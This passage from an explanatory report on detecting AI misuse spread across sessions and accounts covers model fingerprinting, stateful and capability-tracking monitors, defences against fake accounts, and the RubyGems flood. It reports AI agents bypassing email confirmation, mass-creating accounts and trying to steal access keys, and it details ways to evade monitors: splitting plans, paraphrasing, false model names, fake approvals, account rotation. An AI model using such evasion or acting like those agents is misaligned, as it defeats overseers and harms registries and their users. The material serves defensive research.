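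Some fields are harder for an attacker to change than others. A network address is easy to change. Adding delays can disguise the timing of actions but slows the campaign down. Text that one session must pass to another, such as a server address or a stolen password, is harder to disguise because the next session needs it to work. Rare strings are therefore especially useful for linking records, and volunteer investigators without access to company logs have used them too.

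An overseer can also plant a field that is hard to remove, such as a canary made of ordinary language. Chocron and colleagues picked five features at random, such as a page's purpose or a caller's mood, and searched for sessions in which most of them reappeared. On web pages, four or more reappeared in 96.9 percent of marked sessions and 10.6 percent of unmarked ones, which gives a match weight of 3.2. In conversations, three or more reappeared in 96.4 percent of marked sessions and 1.5 percent of unmarked ones, which gives a weight of 6.0. A program that was given the full list of possible features and rewrote any it found lowered the recovery rate to 93.9 percent on web pages and 19.2 percent in conversations.

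Attackers can forge agreement between records as well as disagreement. If someone copies a freight firm's file names and uses its stolen key, their sessions will have a high match weight with the firm's own. It is therefore wise to require agreement on at least one field that outsiders could not have seen.

### Recognising the model and the harness

Much of the 2026 work on recognising agents is about identifying which software is acting. Three studies observed agents from the outside, as a website or a victim would.

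In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website that recorded visitors' network settings, request timing, mouse movements and keystrokes. Six kinds of web agent, 30 human volunteers and three conventional crawlers visited it. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical network settings but differed in how they moved the mouse and typed.

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in the same harness on Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained a classifier on their clicks, scrolls and pauses. Timing was the strongest clue. Random delays made the classifier less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy.

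Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, set traps for attacking agents. One is a fake server that offers access keys only to a caller that names its model and writes several short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. The system breaks these texts into fragments of two to five characters and finds the known model whose usual mix of fragments is closest. To identify the harness, another trap leaks three passwords and keys in different formats. Some harnesses hide certain formats from the model, so the one the agent uses narrows down which harness it is running on. The trap also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness gives up.

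| Study | What it tells apart | Accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Six web agents and humans | 100% | One controlled site, no disguised agents or later versions |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models | F1 of 45% to 96%, depending on model and task | Near chance if the harness changes after training |
| Pasquini and colleagues, from behaviour only | 15 models | 45% to 54% | As low as 36% on an unfamiliar type of task |
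| Pasquini and colleagues, with the declared name | 15 models | 90% to 92% | Falls to 8% if the agent has orders to give a false name |
| Pasquini and colleagues, from the harness trap | Four harnesses | 92% | Most misses were very short sessions |

(F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of real cases it finds.)

Accuracy with declared names depends on agents being honest, and many are, even while attacking. In a test with six models, Pasquini and colleagues told the agents to give the name of another real model. Nearly all complied, but the accuracy of recognition from behaviour fell only from 81 to 77 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 8 to 79 percent when the system trusted a declared name only if it belonged to a model whose writing the system can recognise. A careful attacker could defeat this rule by naming one of those models.

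An unfamiliar model is harder to detect. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier would flag it as unknown. Most results were only modestly better than chance, and the model that the classifier recognised most easily after training on it was among the hardest to flag when left out. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists other things that weaken a behavioural fingerprint, including different system prompts, randomness in how the model picks words, and updates to the model. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) adds that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint, and that evidence about a model's family doesn't prove which version is running.

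None of these methods distinguishes one operator from another. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would treat two agents with the same model and decision process as one system, and Chocron and colleagues make the same objection to model fingerprinting in general. If 15 models and four harnesses were all equally common, there would be 60 combinations, and perfect recognition of both would add a match weight of only log2(60) = 5.9, while the worked example needs 18 to bring its prior odds to even. The fingerprint adds almost nothing for the company that hosts the model, since its log already records which model was used.

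Fingerprints are more useful to a victim, who starts with no such log. If two attacks ran on clearly different models, the victim can rule out a link between them, unless the attacker switches between models. The victim can also use fingerprints to get an idea of which companies to ask for help.

### Recognising the person behind the prompts

Prompts that people write themselves contain traces of their habits. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 users of a public chatbot. Half the prompts were shorter than about 100 characters. When the writer was certain to be among the known users, the paper's best system ranked the right one first 64.2 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. The choice of words in the prompts identified writers better than the meaning did.

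An overseer usually can't assume that the writer is already known. When Patel and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1 percent of strangers passed as a known user, 16 percent of genuine users passed. If m is 0.16 and u is 0.01, a positive result has a weight of 4.0 and a negative one −0.24. A match in style is therefore moderate evidence that the writer is someone on file, while a mismatch is almost no evidence against it.

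Pham and colleagues treated the same problem as a privacy threat and asked whether a model company could identify customers who switch to an anonymous service. They compared new conversations with old ones using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. At a threshold that wrongly accepted 10 percent of unknown users, they recognised at least one conversation from 50 to 75 percent of about 30 coding-agent users, but from at most about 10 percent of 500 to 1,500 general chatbot users.

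The chatbot result looks much worse than Patel and colleagues' 64.2 percent, although both studies used the same collection of conversations, WildChat. However, only Pham and colleagues allowed for unknown writers. They also removed most conversations with identical openings or endings, many of which came from bots. Patel and colleagues' filters did not remove these, so some of their success may come from users who repeatedly pasted the same template.

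The studies also disagree about how well paraphrasing prevents linking. Paraphrasing every prompt lowered Patel and colleagues' figure from 64.2 to 42.9 percent, while Pham and colleagues found that rewriting tools made hardly any difference. Rewriting probably had little effect there because it changes the words but keeps the subject, and embeddings mostly capture the subject. Coding-agent users may also be easier to recognise because they return to the same project, even though Pham and colleagues removed file paths and project names. Matching by subject would help an overseer link sessions that continue one task, but it would help less if someone deliberately gave the parts of a plan different subjects.

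People who write at length are easier to identify. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used language models to connect pseudonymous online accounts to each other and to real identities, and did better than older methods. The models search for personal details as well as style, so the method depends on people revealing things about themselves. An attacker who gives brief technical instructions may never do that.

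All of this evidence concerns text written by people. In an automated campaign, an orchestrator writes most of the prompts, so their style comes from a model that many others also use. The only remaining trace of the operator is the template that the orchestrator fills in. An unusual template, like a rare string, is strong evidence that records are linked, unless the operator has a model rewrite it for each session.

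Linking works much better when an operator wants to be recognisable. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) presents AgentAnchor, which hides a code identifying the owner in an agent's sequence of actions. In tests, it identified the right owner after several kinds of changes to the log, provided the checker could combine enough steps, but heavy damage to the log erased the code. If an operator reused a session identifier, someone else could forge actions that the system attributed to that operator. AgentAnchor can distinguish between operators who use the same model, which model fingerprints cannot do, but it only covers operators who chose to install it.

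## Detecting a split plan in live traffic

The record-linkage methods work on a finished log, and an attack may be over by then. A company that hosts a model would rather interrupt a split plan while it is under way. To do that, the company has to judge each request within seconds and compare it with requests from other sessions and accounts.

### Why each conversation looks harmless

Most safety monitors read one conversation at a time and score how harmful it looks. This fails on split plans, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines as plans whose harm exists only in the combined contents of several messages. If a plan needs five answers and each conversation supplies one, even a perfect monitor of single conversations would call all five harmless, because the information it lacks is in the other conversations.

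Real plans are rarely split so cleanly. The same paper notes that an agent often does some smaller harm, such as taking credentials, several requests before the one that completes the plan. A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can catch those steps, so it still stops some split attacks.

Splitting a task also makes models more likely to help. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the parts of two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a firebomb, in 1,080 runs. They counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the project needed. The success rate was 18.7 percent when the whole project came in one prompt, 26 percent when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4 percent when each part went to a new session. Refusals made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions. Splitting made no meaningful difference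 with Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4.

### Clustering requests across accounts

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues published an "online stateful monitor". It is online because it handles requests as they arrive, and stateful because it remembers earlier ones from every account. For each request, it does the following:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
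2. **Embed.** Another model turns the same text into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. **Assign.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster and puts the request in the closest one. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
4. **Accumulate.** Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without exact duplicates.
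5. **Escalate.** If the request's own score is high, or if the cluster holds enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it. All other requests go through.

A cluster holds enough evidence when a set number of earlier conversations each score above a minimum and the highest scores add up to more than a threshold. Suppose the rule requires three conversations scoring at least 0.4 each, with a total above 1.5, and the standard monitor refuses a request outright only at 0.9. Three accounts have sent requests scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6. All are well below 0.9, but they total 1.55, so the next request to join the cluster goes to the language model. The model is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

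Clusters also make the monitor fast enough for live use. If a million earlier conversations form 10,000 clusters, a new request needs 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the conversations would take far longer than either.

#### Results

In the test attack, one model split hacking-contest exercises into pieces and gave the pieces to other agents in separate conversations. Brown and colleagues mixed these conversations into ordinary coding and web-browsing traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

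| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor does better at every setting in the table. The clearest gain is in the last two rows, where it catches the same share of campaigns with less than half the wrongful refusals. It still misses a third of campaigns at the 1.47 percent setting. Brown and colleagues found that its advantage narrows as benign traffic grows, and a large model company probably has far more than 100 benign conversations for every harmful one.

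Counting a campaign as caught after a single refusal also makes any monitor look better than it is. A monitor that refused 1.47 percent of conversations at random would catch about 14 percent of ten-conversation campaigns. An attacker who is refused once may just reword the request.

Catching a campaign early matters as much as catching it at all. With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, the attacker completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection in the slowest cases (99th percentile), compared with 37.2 under a standard monitor. These figures include missed campaigns at their full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

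The language model in the last step delayed about 1 percent of requests. The other 99 percent never reached it, so they took roughly as long as they would with a standard monitor.

#### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. Unlike a real attacker, they could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments. They produced more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

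The monitor had two weaknesses. First, renaming files or describing tasks in different words could spread one campaign over several neighbouring clusters, so that none of them gathered enough evidence. Brown and colleagues responded by having the monitor look at a set of related clusters for each request. Second, ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false alarms. Removing duplicates and showing the language model only the most suspicious entries reduced the false alarms.

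Some testers attacked the language model directly by planting fake approvals and fake monitor results in their conversations. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82 percent. It was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. People who write jailbreaks try many versions of the same prompt, often under new user IDs, and the versions end up in the same cluster.

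The design depends on the parts of a plan resembling one another, and they may not. In the clinic example from the beginning, one session listed public web servers and another sorted patient files by date. These requests have different subjects, so they would probably be assigned to different clusters. An index of rare strings, such as the clinic's name or a server address, could connect them.

### Counting what each user has obtained

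Magnet, which Isak and Dressman published in August 2026, tracks what a user has obtained, regardless of the reason the user gave. An attacker can easily describe a fake login page as part of a website migration, but still ends up with the page.

Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of harmful product requires. For each session, a language model reads only the assistant's output and marks each capability as 1 (obtained) or 0 (not obtained). Magnet then combines all of a user's sessions with a logical OR, which marks a capability as 1 if it is 1 in any session. It flags the user once the combined list covers a chosen fraction of what some product requires.

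Suppose a phishing kit requires four capabilities, and Magnet flags anyone who has three of them. One user's week might look like this:

| Session | Password form | Email template | Email-sending code | Hosting instructions | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: builds a login page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Tuesday: plans a birthday dinner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| Wednesday: redesigns the login page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 |
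| Thursday: writes a password-reset email | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Friday: writes a script that sends email | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| All sessions joined by OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 4 |

Magnet flags the user on Friday. The birthday dinner and the second login page have no effect, so an attacker can't hide the important sessions by adding harmless or repeated ones.

The attacker can avoid detection by changing accounts. If the Thursday and Friday sessions ran under a second user ID, one account would have one capability and the other would have two, and Magnet would flag neither. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that their tests assume an attacker who keeps a single user ID and doesn't adapt. They suggest linking sessions by something harder to replace, such as a payment card or a device fingerprint. Limiting account creation would also help, because it would force an attacker to do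 more under each account.

The example also shows how Magnet could flag an innocent person. A developer who builds an online shop needs all four capabilities: customer logins, password-reset emails, code to send those emails and somewhere to host the site. The joined list never loses an entry, so the risk increases the longer someone uses the service. An operator could let old entries expire, but a patient attacker could then wait for them to expire before continuing.

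Magnet also finds only products that experts have already broken down into capabilities. The online stateful monitor doesn't need this breakdown, but it does need a policy that defines misuse.

#### Magnet against a compressed history

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The per-session detector judges each session separately. The compression detector selects the 20 messages from the user's whole history that most resemble known harmful capabilities, and a language model judges them together.

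| Detector | Attacks found | Flags that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Reading across sessions clearly helps, but Magnet's lead over the compression detector is too small to show which is better. The percentages fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 benign histories, in which case Magnet would have found 126 attacks and the compression detector 121.

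A stronger argument for Magnet is that an attacker can fill up a short list by repeating one suspicious session many times. The copies can take most of the 20 places and push out the other parts of the plan. In a test on 100 attacks, 25-fold repetition lowered the share that the compression detector found from 59 to 43 percent, and Magnet's share from 73 to 66 percent. The results were uneven, though, as the compression detector found 71 percent at 15-fold repetition, more than with no repetition. Removing near-duplicates before choosing the 20 messages might also solve much of the problem.

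### A benchmark of 26 attack types

The compression detector follows a design from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026). The paper introduced CSTM-Bench, a benchmark for detecting attacks spread over many sessions.

Its 26 attack types differ in how the pieces combine. In a mosaic attack, someone asks many harmless questions and assembles the answers into, say, a map of a company's internal network. In semantic laundering, one session summarises a secret as neutral prose and a later session sends the summary out as a routine report. Other attacks build up gradually, for example through small requests that widen what an agent is willing to do. A few target the monitor with messages that look harmless separately but form an instruction to the reviewing model in the combined transcript.

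Whether a request breaks the rules depends on the agent's job, so each scenario has one of seven "identity anchors", short descriptions of what an agent may do and must never do. The seven cover customer support, data processing, code review, financial advice, software deployment, office assistance and cryptocurrency. For example, running a command may be normal for the deployment agent but breaks the rules for the customer-support agent.

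The benchmark has two test sets, each with 26 attacks and 28 benign scenarios. Half of the benign scenarios are deliberately confusing, for example a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request. The first set contains the attacks as generated. For the second, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded sessions that a single-session judge had flagged, trying up to six times to make each one look innocent. It had to keep details such as web addresses, file names and tool names unchanged.

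Azarafrooz tested three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judges each session alone, one reads the full log in order, and one reads up to 50 messages that stand out from the rest.

| Detector | Original attacks found, of 26 | Reworded attacks found, of 26 | False alarms on ordinary work, of 14 | False alarms on confusing work, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
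| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The single-session detector caught all the original attacks, but it also raised false alarms on 12 of the 28 benign scenarios. Its perfect score on the attacks means that each one contained at least one session that looked wrong by itself, so only the reworded set tests whether a detector can find a plan that can't be seen in any single session.

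Even with the full log, the model did surprisingly badly on that set, missing half the attacks. No log filled more than 15 percent of the model's context window, so it received every message, and a larger window would not fix the problem. In six cases it missed an attack that the single-session detector caught, probably because one odd session was hard to notice among 20 or more routine ones.

The rewording worked by presenting the sessions as authorised tests or approved exercises, and the models often treated them as such. But the web addresses and file names remained. Matching those strings exactly could have linked the sessions however they were presented, but none of the three detectors did this.

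These results are a reason to try selecting messages, but they don't prove that it works better. Azarafrooz acknowledges that, with so few scenarios, the uncertainty is larger than most of the differences between detectors. The tests also used synthetic data, first-draft prompts and models from one company.

Each scenario also gives the detector about 20 sessions that already belong together. Magnet has a similar advantage because its sessions are grouped by user ID. Only the online stateful monitor has to find related sessions among everyone's traffic, so its lower scores don't mean it is a worse detector.

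An overseer could combine the designs by clustering related accounts and then joining their capability lists as Magnet does. But a false link would do more damage here. Joining lists can only add capabilities, so a cluster of several innocent developers could soon appear to have everything a phishing kit requires.

### Coordinated accounts on social media

Social media researchers have long looked for groups of accounts run by the same operator. A common method, used in *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), connects accounts that share more links, hashtags and words than chance would explain. Such methods can give less weight to popular items, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes. According to *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, they worked well partly because people paid to run fake accounts put little effort into making them different. With language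 models, this takes almost no effort. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted AI-written campaigns into a collection of 1.07 million real Telegram messages. Detectors that relied on identical text, shared links or timing failed once a campaign reworded its posts, spread them out or dropped the links. Detectors that compared meaning still found loud campaigns, but not quiet ones. Every detector failed when the background posts were also AI-written, which made them much more alike. A company whose whole log comes from a few models may have the same problem. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) scores each message for signs of AI writing, then combines the scores by user, time and topic. This method recovered planted campaigns and found growing coordinated activity in data from the 2024 US election. A model company can't use the same signal, because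 AI wrote all of its model's answers, but it can combine other weak scores in this way.

### False alarms at scale

A false-positive rate of 1.47 percent means 14,700 wrongful refusals in a million benign conversations. If these were spread evenly across customers, someone who had 100 conversations would have a 77 percent chance of at least one. But they would probably fall mostly on people whose normal work resembles an attack, such as security researchers. Brown and colleagues warn that the strict policy in their tests can block legitimate defensive work.

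The value of an alarm depends on how many real campaigns there are. Suppose the million benign conversations hide ten campaigns, and the monitor catches 65.8 percent of them, as it did in the test:

1. The monitor catches 10 × 0.658 = 6.6 campaigns.
2. It wrongly refuses 1,000,000 × 0.0147 = 14,700 conversations.
3. For every campaign caught, there are 14,700 / 6.58 = about 2,230 wrongful refusals.

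Magnet has the same problem. With its 336 scenarios split evenly, it would have raised about six false alarms among 168 benign histories, a rate of 3.6 percent. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker, Magnet would flag about 48 innocent users for each attacker it found, even though about 95 percent of its flags in the test were correct.

A second, stricter stage could check the alarms before anyone acted on them. The next table shows the results if this stage keeps 90 percent of the campaigns the monitor caught, or 5.9 campaigns, and a person needs ten minutes to review each remaining false alarm.

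| Share of false alarms that pass the second stage | False alarms left | False alarms per real campaign | Time to review them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,470 | 248 | 245 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 147 | 25 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 2,500 | 6 | 1 | 1 hour |

For half the remaining alarms to be real, the second stage must let through no more than one in 2,500 false alarms while keeping nine in ten real campaigns, which is equivalent to a match weight of about 11. A team that can spare three working days per million conversations could use a second stage that lets through one in 100 false alarms.

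Even one in 100 would be difficult to achieve if the second stage read the same text as the first. The 1.47 percent remains after a language model has compared the suspicious conversations, so the easy mistakes are gone. Another model would probably be misled by many of the same conversations.

The second stage therefore needs a different kind of evidence. It could check whether a password or file from one session appeared in another, whether the accounts share a payment card, or whether the server being scanned belongs to the customer. A security researcher and an attacker may ask for the same scan, but the researcher can usually show permission from the server's owner.

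Checks like these can take hours, which is fast enough for deciding whether to suspend an account but too slow for deciding whether to answer a request. While the checks run, the company can either refuse every suspicious request and accept the 14,700 mistakes, or let the requests through and risk the attack finishing before the checks do.

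## Dealing with fresh and disposable accounts

Suspending an account achieves little if its owner can open another one a minute later. A new user ID resets Magnet's count to zero, and a new account has no history to compare with its current behaviour. An overseer can make accounts harder to get, or look for signs that a new account is linked to older ones. Computer scientists have known since 2002 that fully preventing fake accounts requires someone to vouch for identities.

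### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur of Microsoft Research studied networks in which computers that know nothing about each other share work, such as storing copies of files. Keeping several copies protects a file only if different parties hold them. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as many different parties, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

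If nobody vouches for two identities, they can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one party could not do alone. Douceur describes three such tests. A computer can ask all the identities to reply within a short time. It can make each one store a large amount of random data and then ask for excerpts. It can also give each one a puzzle, which is to find text that, when combined with a random value, produces a hash ending in a certain number of zero bits. Each extra zero bit doubles the average work needed to solve the puzzle, but checking the answer stays easy.

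All such tests must be easy enough for the least powerful honest participant to pass, so a party with k times the minimum resources can present about k identities. If an old phone must be able to pass, an attacker whose servers can do the work of 5,000 old phones can hold 5,000 identities.

The tests must also happen simultaneously. Otherwise, the attacker can pass one and then reuse the same machine for the next. With a ten-minute puzzle, even one old phone could collect 144 identities a day. Storage tests are a partial exception because the tester can keep asking for excerpts, but then honest participants have to give up most of their disk space permanently.

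Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones doesn't stop an attacker from accumulating identities. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker who obtains ten identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain many identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 honest members, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 1,000 identities that each have enough vouchers.

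To act as the central authority that Douceur's result calls for, a model company must know which of the accounts it issues share an owner. Issuing the accounts doesn't tell it this, so it has to check or rely on someone who has. A service that asks for a phone number, for instance, relies on phone companies to limit how many numbers a person can get. Douceur warns that a system relying on an outside authority can lose its protection when that authority changes its practices for unrelated reasons. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that trusted certification was the most common proposal, but noted that the authority must still make sure everyone gets exactly one identity. Douceur offers no method for doing so.

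### Payment, computation and delay

The simplest response is to require a fee or a computing puzzle for each new account. This works poorly when attackers have much more money or computing power than honest newcomers, as they often do. A fee that a student can pay is trivial for a criminal group, let alone a government, and puzzles are especially weak against anyone who already owns AI chips.

A waiting period for new accounts works only if the attacker is in a hurry. An attacker who plans ahead can open 1,000 accounts on the same day, so a week's delay adds only a week to the whole campaign. Low usage limits for new accounts work better against plans that need a lot of output, because the attacker then needs more accounts. They help much less when a plan is split into small pieces, since each account has little to do.

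Services could also once rely on the human time needed to fill in forms and solve puzzles to slow the creation of accounts. The UK institute's exercise showed that an AI agent can now do both.

Payment also leaves a record. If 40 new accounts share one card, the overseer has a strong reason to link them, even if the fee was only a dollar.

### Verified customers

A company can instead ask customers for an identity document, as banks do. This assumes that the document is genuine and belongs to the applicant, and that the company notices when someone reuses it. When OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations using its API in April 2025, one government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. A person with one ID could still verify about four organisations a year, but could not verify them in large numbers.

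Attackers can use forged documents, shell companies or people paid to sign up to get past sign-up checks, or they can look for a sign-up route with weaker checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) names educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the routes that attackers exploited most often for fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for all three. Some of the accounts reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, where the model company may have to rely on the cloud company's checks.

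### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer, without revealing who the person is. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. One way to build it works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person and has no earlier credential. It then signs a credential tied to a secret key on the person's phone.
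2. When the person opens an account, the phone combines the secret key with the name of the service to produce a pseudonym.
3. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the service that a valid credential lies behind the pseudonym without revealing which one.
4. If the person tries to open a second account at the same service, the phone produces the same pseudonym, and the service can refuse.

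Each service receives a different pseudonym for the same person. Even if two services and the issuer compare records, they can't tell from the pseudonyms that both belong to one person. This protects people's privacy, but it also prevents an overseer from using the credential to link the parts of a plan split between two model companies. Within one company, the credential limits how many accounts a person can have and makes a ban last, because the person can't return under a new pseudonym.

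Each person can get only one credential from each issuer, so a service that accepts five issuers may let one person open five accounts. A more serious problem is that people can sell or lend their credentials. Issuers can make credentials expire, and services can periodically ask for a fresh face scan, but a paid helper can renew the credential or sit for the scan. The scheme would still force an attacker who wants 1,000 accounts to recruit about 1,000 people, any of whom might expose the operation. People who lend their credentials also risk losing their own access to the service.

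An honest person may also let an agent use the credential. The credential then proves that a person stands behind the account, but not that the person chose or even knew about a particular action.

### Trust graphs

In a network that links people who know each other, an attacker can create any number of false identities and connect them to one another, but must fool a real person to get each link to an honest user. Haifeng Yu and colleagues used this limit in SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), which accept or reject an identity based on its position in the network.

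In SybilGuard, every user randomly pairs incoming links with outgoing links and keeps the pairing fixed, so a route that arrives through one link always leaves through its partner. An honest user accepts a newcomer if their routes through the network cross. Few links connect honest users to the false identities, so routes from honest users mostly stay among honest users, and routes from the false identities can reach honest users only through those links. Because the pairings are fixed, routes that enter through the same link follow the same path afterwards, which limits how many false identities can gain acceptance.

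For a network of n honest users, the limits grow as follows:

| System | Growth in accepted false identities per link to an honest user | Approximate number in tests with a million users |
|---|---|---|
| SybilGuard | √n × log n | 2,000 |
| SybilLimit | log n | 10 |

An attacker who tricked 50 honest people into a link could therefore get about 100,000 false identities past SybilGuard, but only about 500 past SybilLimit. Both limits assume that a random route through the honest part of the network soon has a fair chance of being anywhere in it. Later measurements found that many real social networks are more divided than this assumption allows. The limits also offer little protection if people accept friend requests from strangers, because the attacker can then get thousands of links.

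New agent accounts have no such network. Customers of a model company aren't normally linked to each other, so an honest new account looks as isolated as a false one. Letting agents vouch for each other would not create a useful network, because an agent can produce endorsements with almost no effort, as one did for its own malicious code in the UK institute's exercise. A trust graph could cover the people who own the agents, but only if the service already knew who they were.

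### What 1,000 accounts might cost

All the prices in this example are illustrative. They include what an attacker would pay a supplier to get past the check.

| Check at sign-up | Price per account | Price of 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | $0.05 | $50 |
| Phone number and payment card | $5 | $5,000 |
| Identity document and live face scan | $100 | $100,000 |

Suppose a fraud would earn $20,000 and needs 1,000 accounts. It breaks even at $20 per account, so only the strictest check would make it unprofitable. A company hoping to save millions of dollars by copying a rival's model would still find 1,000 accounts worth buying at $100 each.

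The number of accounts an attack needs matters as much as their price. If the same $20,000 fraud needed only five accounts, they would cost $500 at the strictest level. The clinic attack in the first section used two accounts and a stolen key. Raising the price of accounts therefore works well against floods of accounts but poorly against small, carefully divided plans.

Faster detection raises the attacker's costs without charging honest customers anything. An attacker who needs 100 working accounts at all times for 30 days has to buy 300 if each survives for ten days, but 3,000 if each survives for one day. At $5 each, the bill rises from $1,500 to $15,000, and at $100 each, from $30,000 to $300,000.

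Stricter checks at sign-up take honest people's time. If a document and face scan took ten minutes, a million customers would spend about 167,000 hours on them. The price of stolen accounts also limits the benefit of these checks. If criminals sell stolen accounts for $20, an attacker won't pay $100 for a new one, so stricter checks will mostly shift demand to stolen accounts.

### The RubyGems flood

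RubyGems is the public registry where Ruby programmers publish and download code packages. On May 11, 2026, new accounts began uploading large numbers of junk packages to it. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, a post by the security company Mend.io, reports that an engineer on the RubyGems security team found a flaw that let someone open accounts in bulk. The engineer wrote a fix, but the attacker opened thousands of accounts before it went live. RubyGems suspended registrations on May 12. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* reported that they would stay closed until the maintainers tightened the limits on how fast anyone could create accounts. Registrations reopened on May 16.

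In September, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) used the public packages to attribute the flood to a swarm of OpenAI's internal agents. It also found that the agents had bypassed the registry's email confirmation, and it counted more than 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12. Mend.io's post, written while registrations were still closed, gives "tens of thousands", and RubyGems reported removing more than 500. The number of packages is therefore uncertain, and only Mend.io gives the figure of thousands of accounts.

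The accounts were too new to have a reputation, so investigators had to link them by what they uploaded. Socket, another security company, had found packages in May that shared an unusual design. They contained built-in RubyGems credentials, collected public pages from three London councils' websites, and published the results as more packages. Socket could not tell whether this was spam, a misdirected data collector or a test of the registry.

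The package names also contain clues. One in Kitts and colleagues' list is "chatoaitestgit1778552630". Four others follow the same pattern, with "git" replaced by the name or abbreviation of another version-control system. The digits match Unix timestamps, which count seconds since the start of 1970, and put all five names within 33 seconds of each other early on May 12. Unrelated people are unlikely to have produced that series.

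Linking the packages to each other is easier than linking them to OpenAI. The evidence for OpenAI varies in strength:

- An AI-text detector rated the packages that the investigators tested as entirely AI-written. This suggests that an AI wrote them but not whose.
- Hundreds of package names contained "oai", 15 packages gave "oai" as their author, and one gave a contact address beginning with "openai". An impostor could have typed all of these.
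- The packages resembled the work of agents that had used a German wiki as a message board, and which OpenAI has confirmed were its own. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the investigators as finding that 1,397 packages mentioned r.jina.ai, a web-reading service that the wiki agents used heavily. Agents that uploaded packages in June also accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents.

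In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison considered the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing evidence. The 49 shared files are particularly hard to explain as imitation, because the report describing the wiki agents came out only in September. But those files connect the wiki agents to the 83 packages uploaded on June 18, not to the flood in May. The May packages sought different files of a similar kind, and anyone can use r.jina.ai, so the case for the May flood is good but less direct.

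RubyGems said it could not establish from its own evidence who was responsible (Adlam, *RubyGems May Attack*). It also found no evidence that the agents' attempts to steal other users' access keys had succeeded. OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*). That is compatible with the investigators' account, in which the agents misused the registry to look up public information.

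### The accounts used to copy Claude

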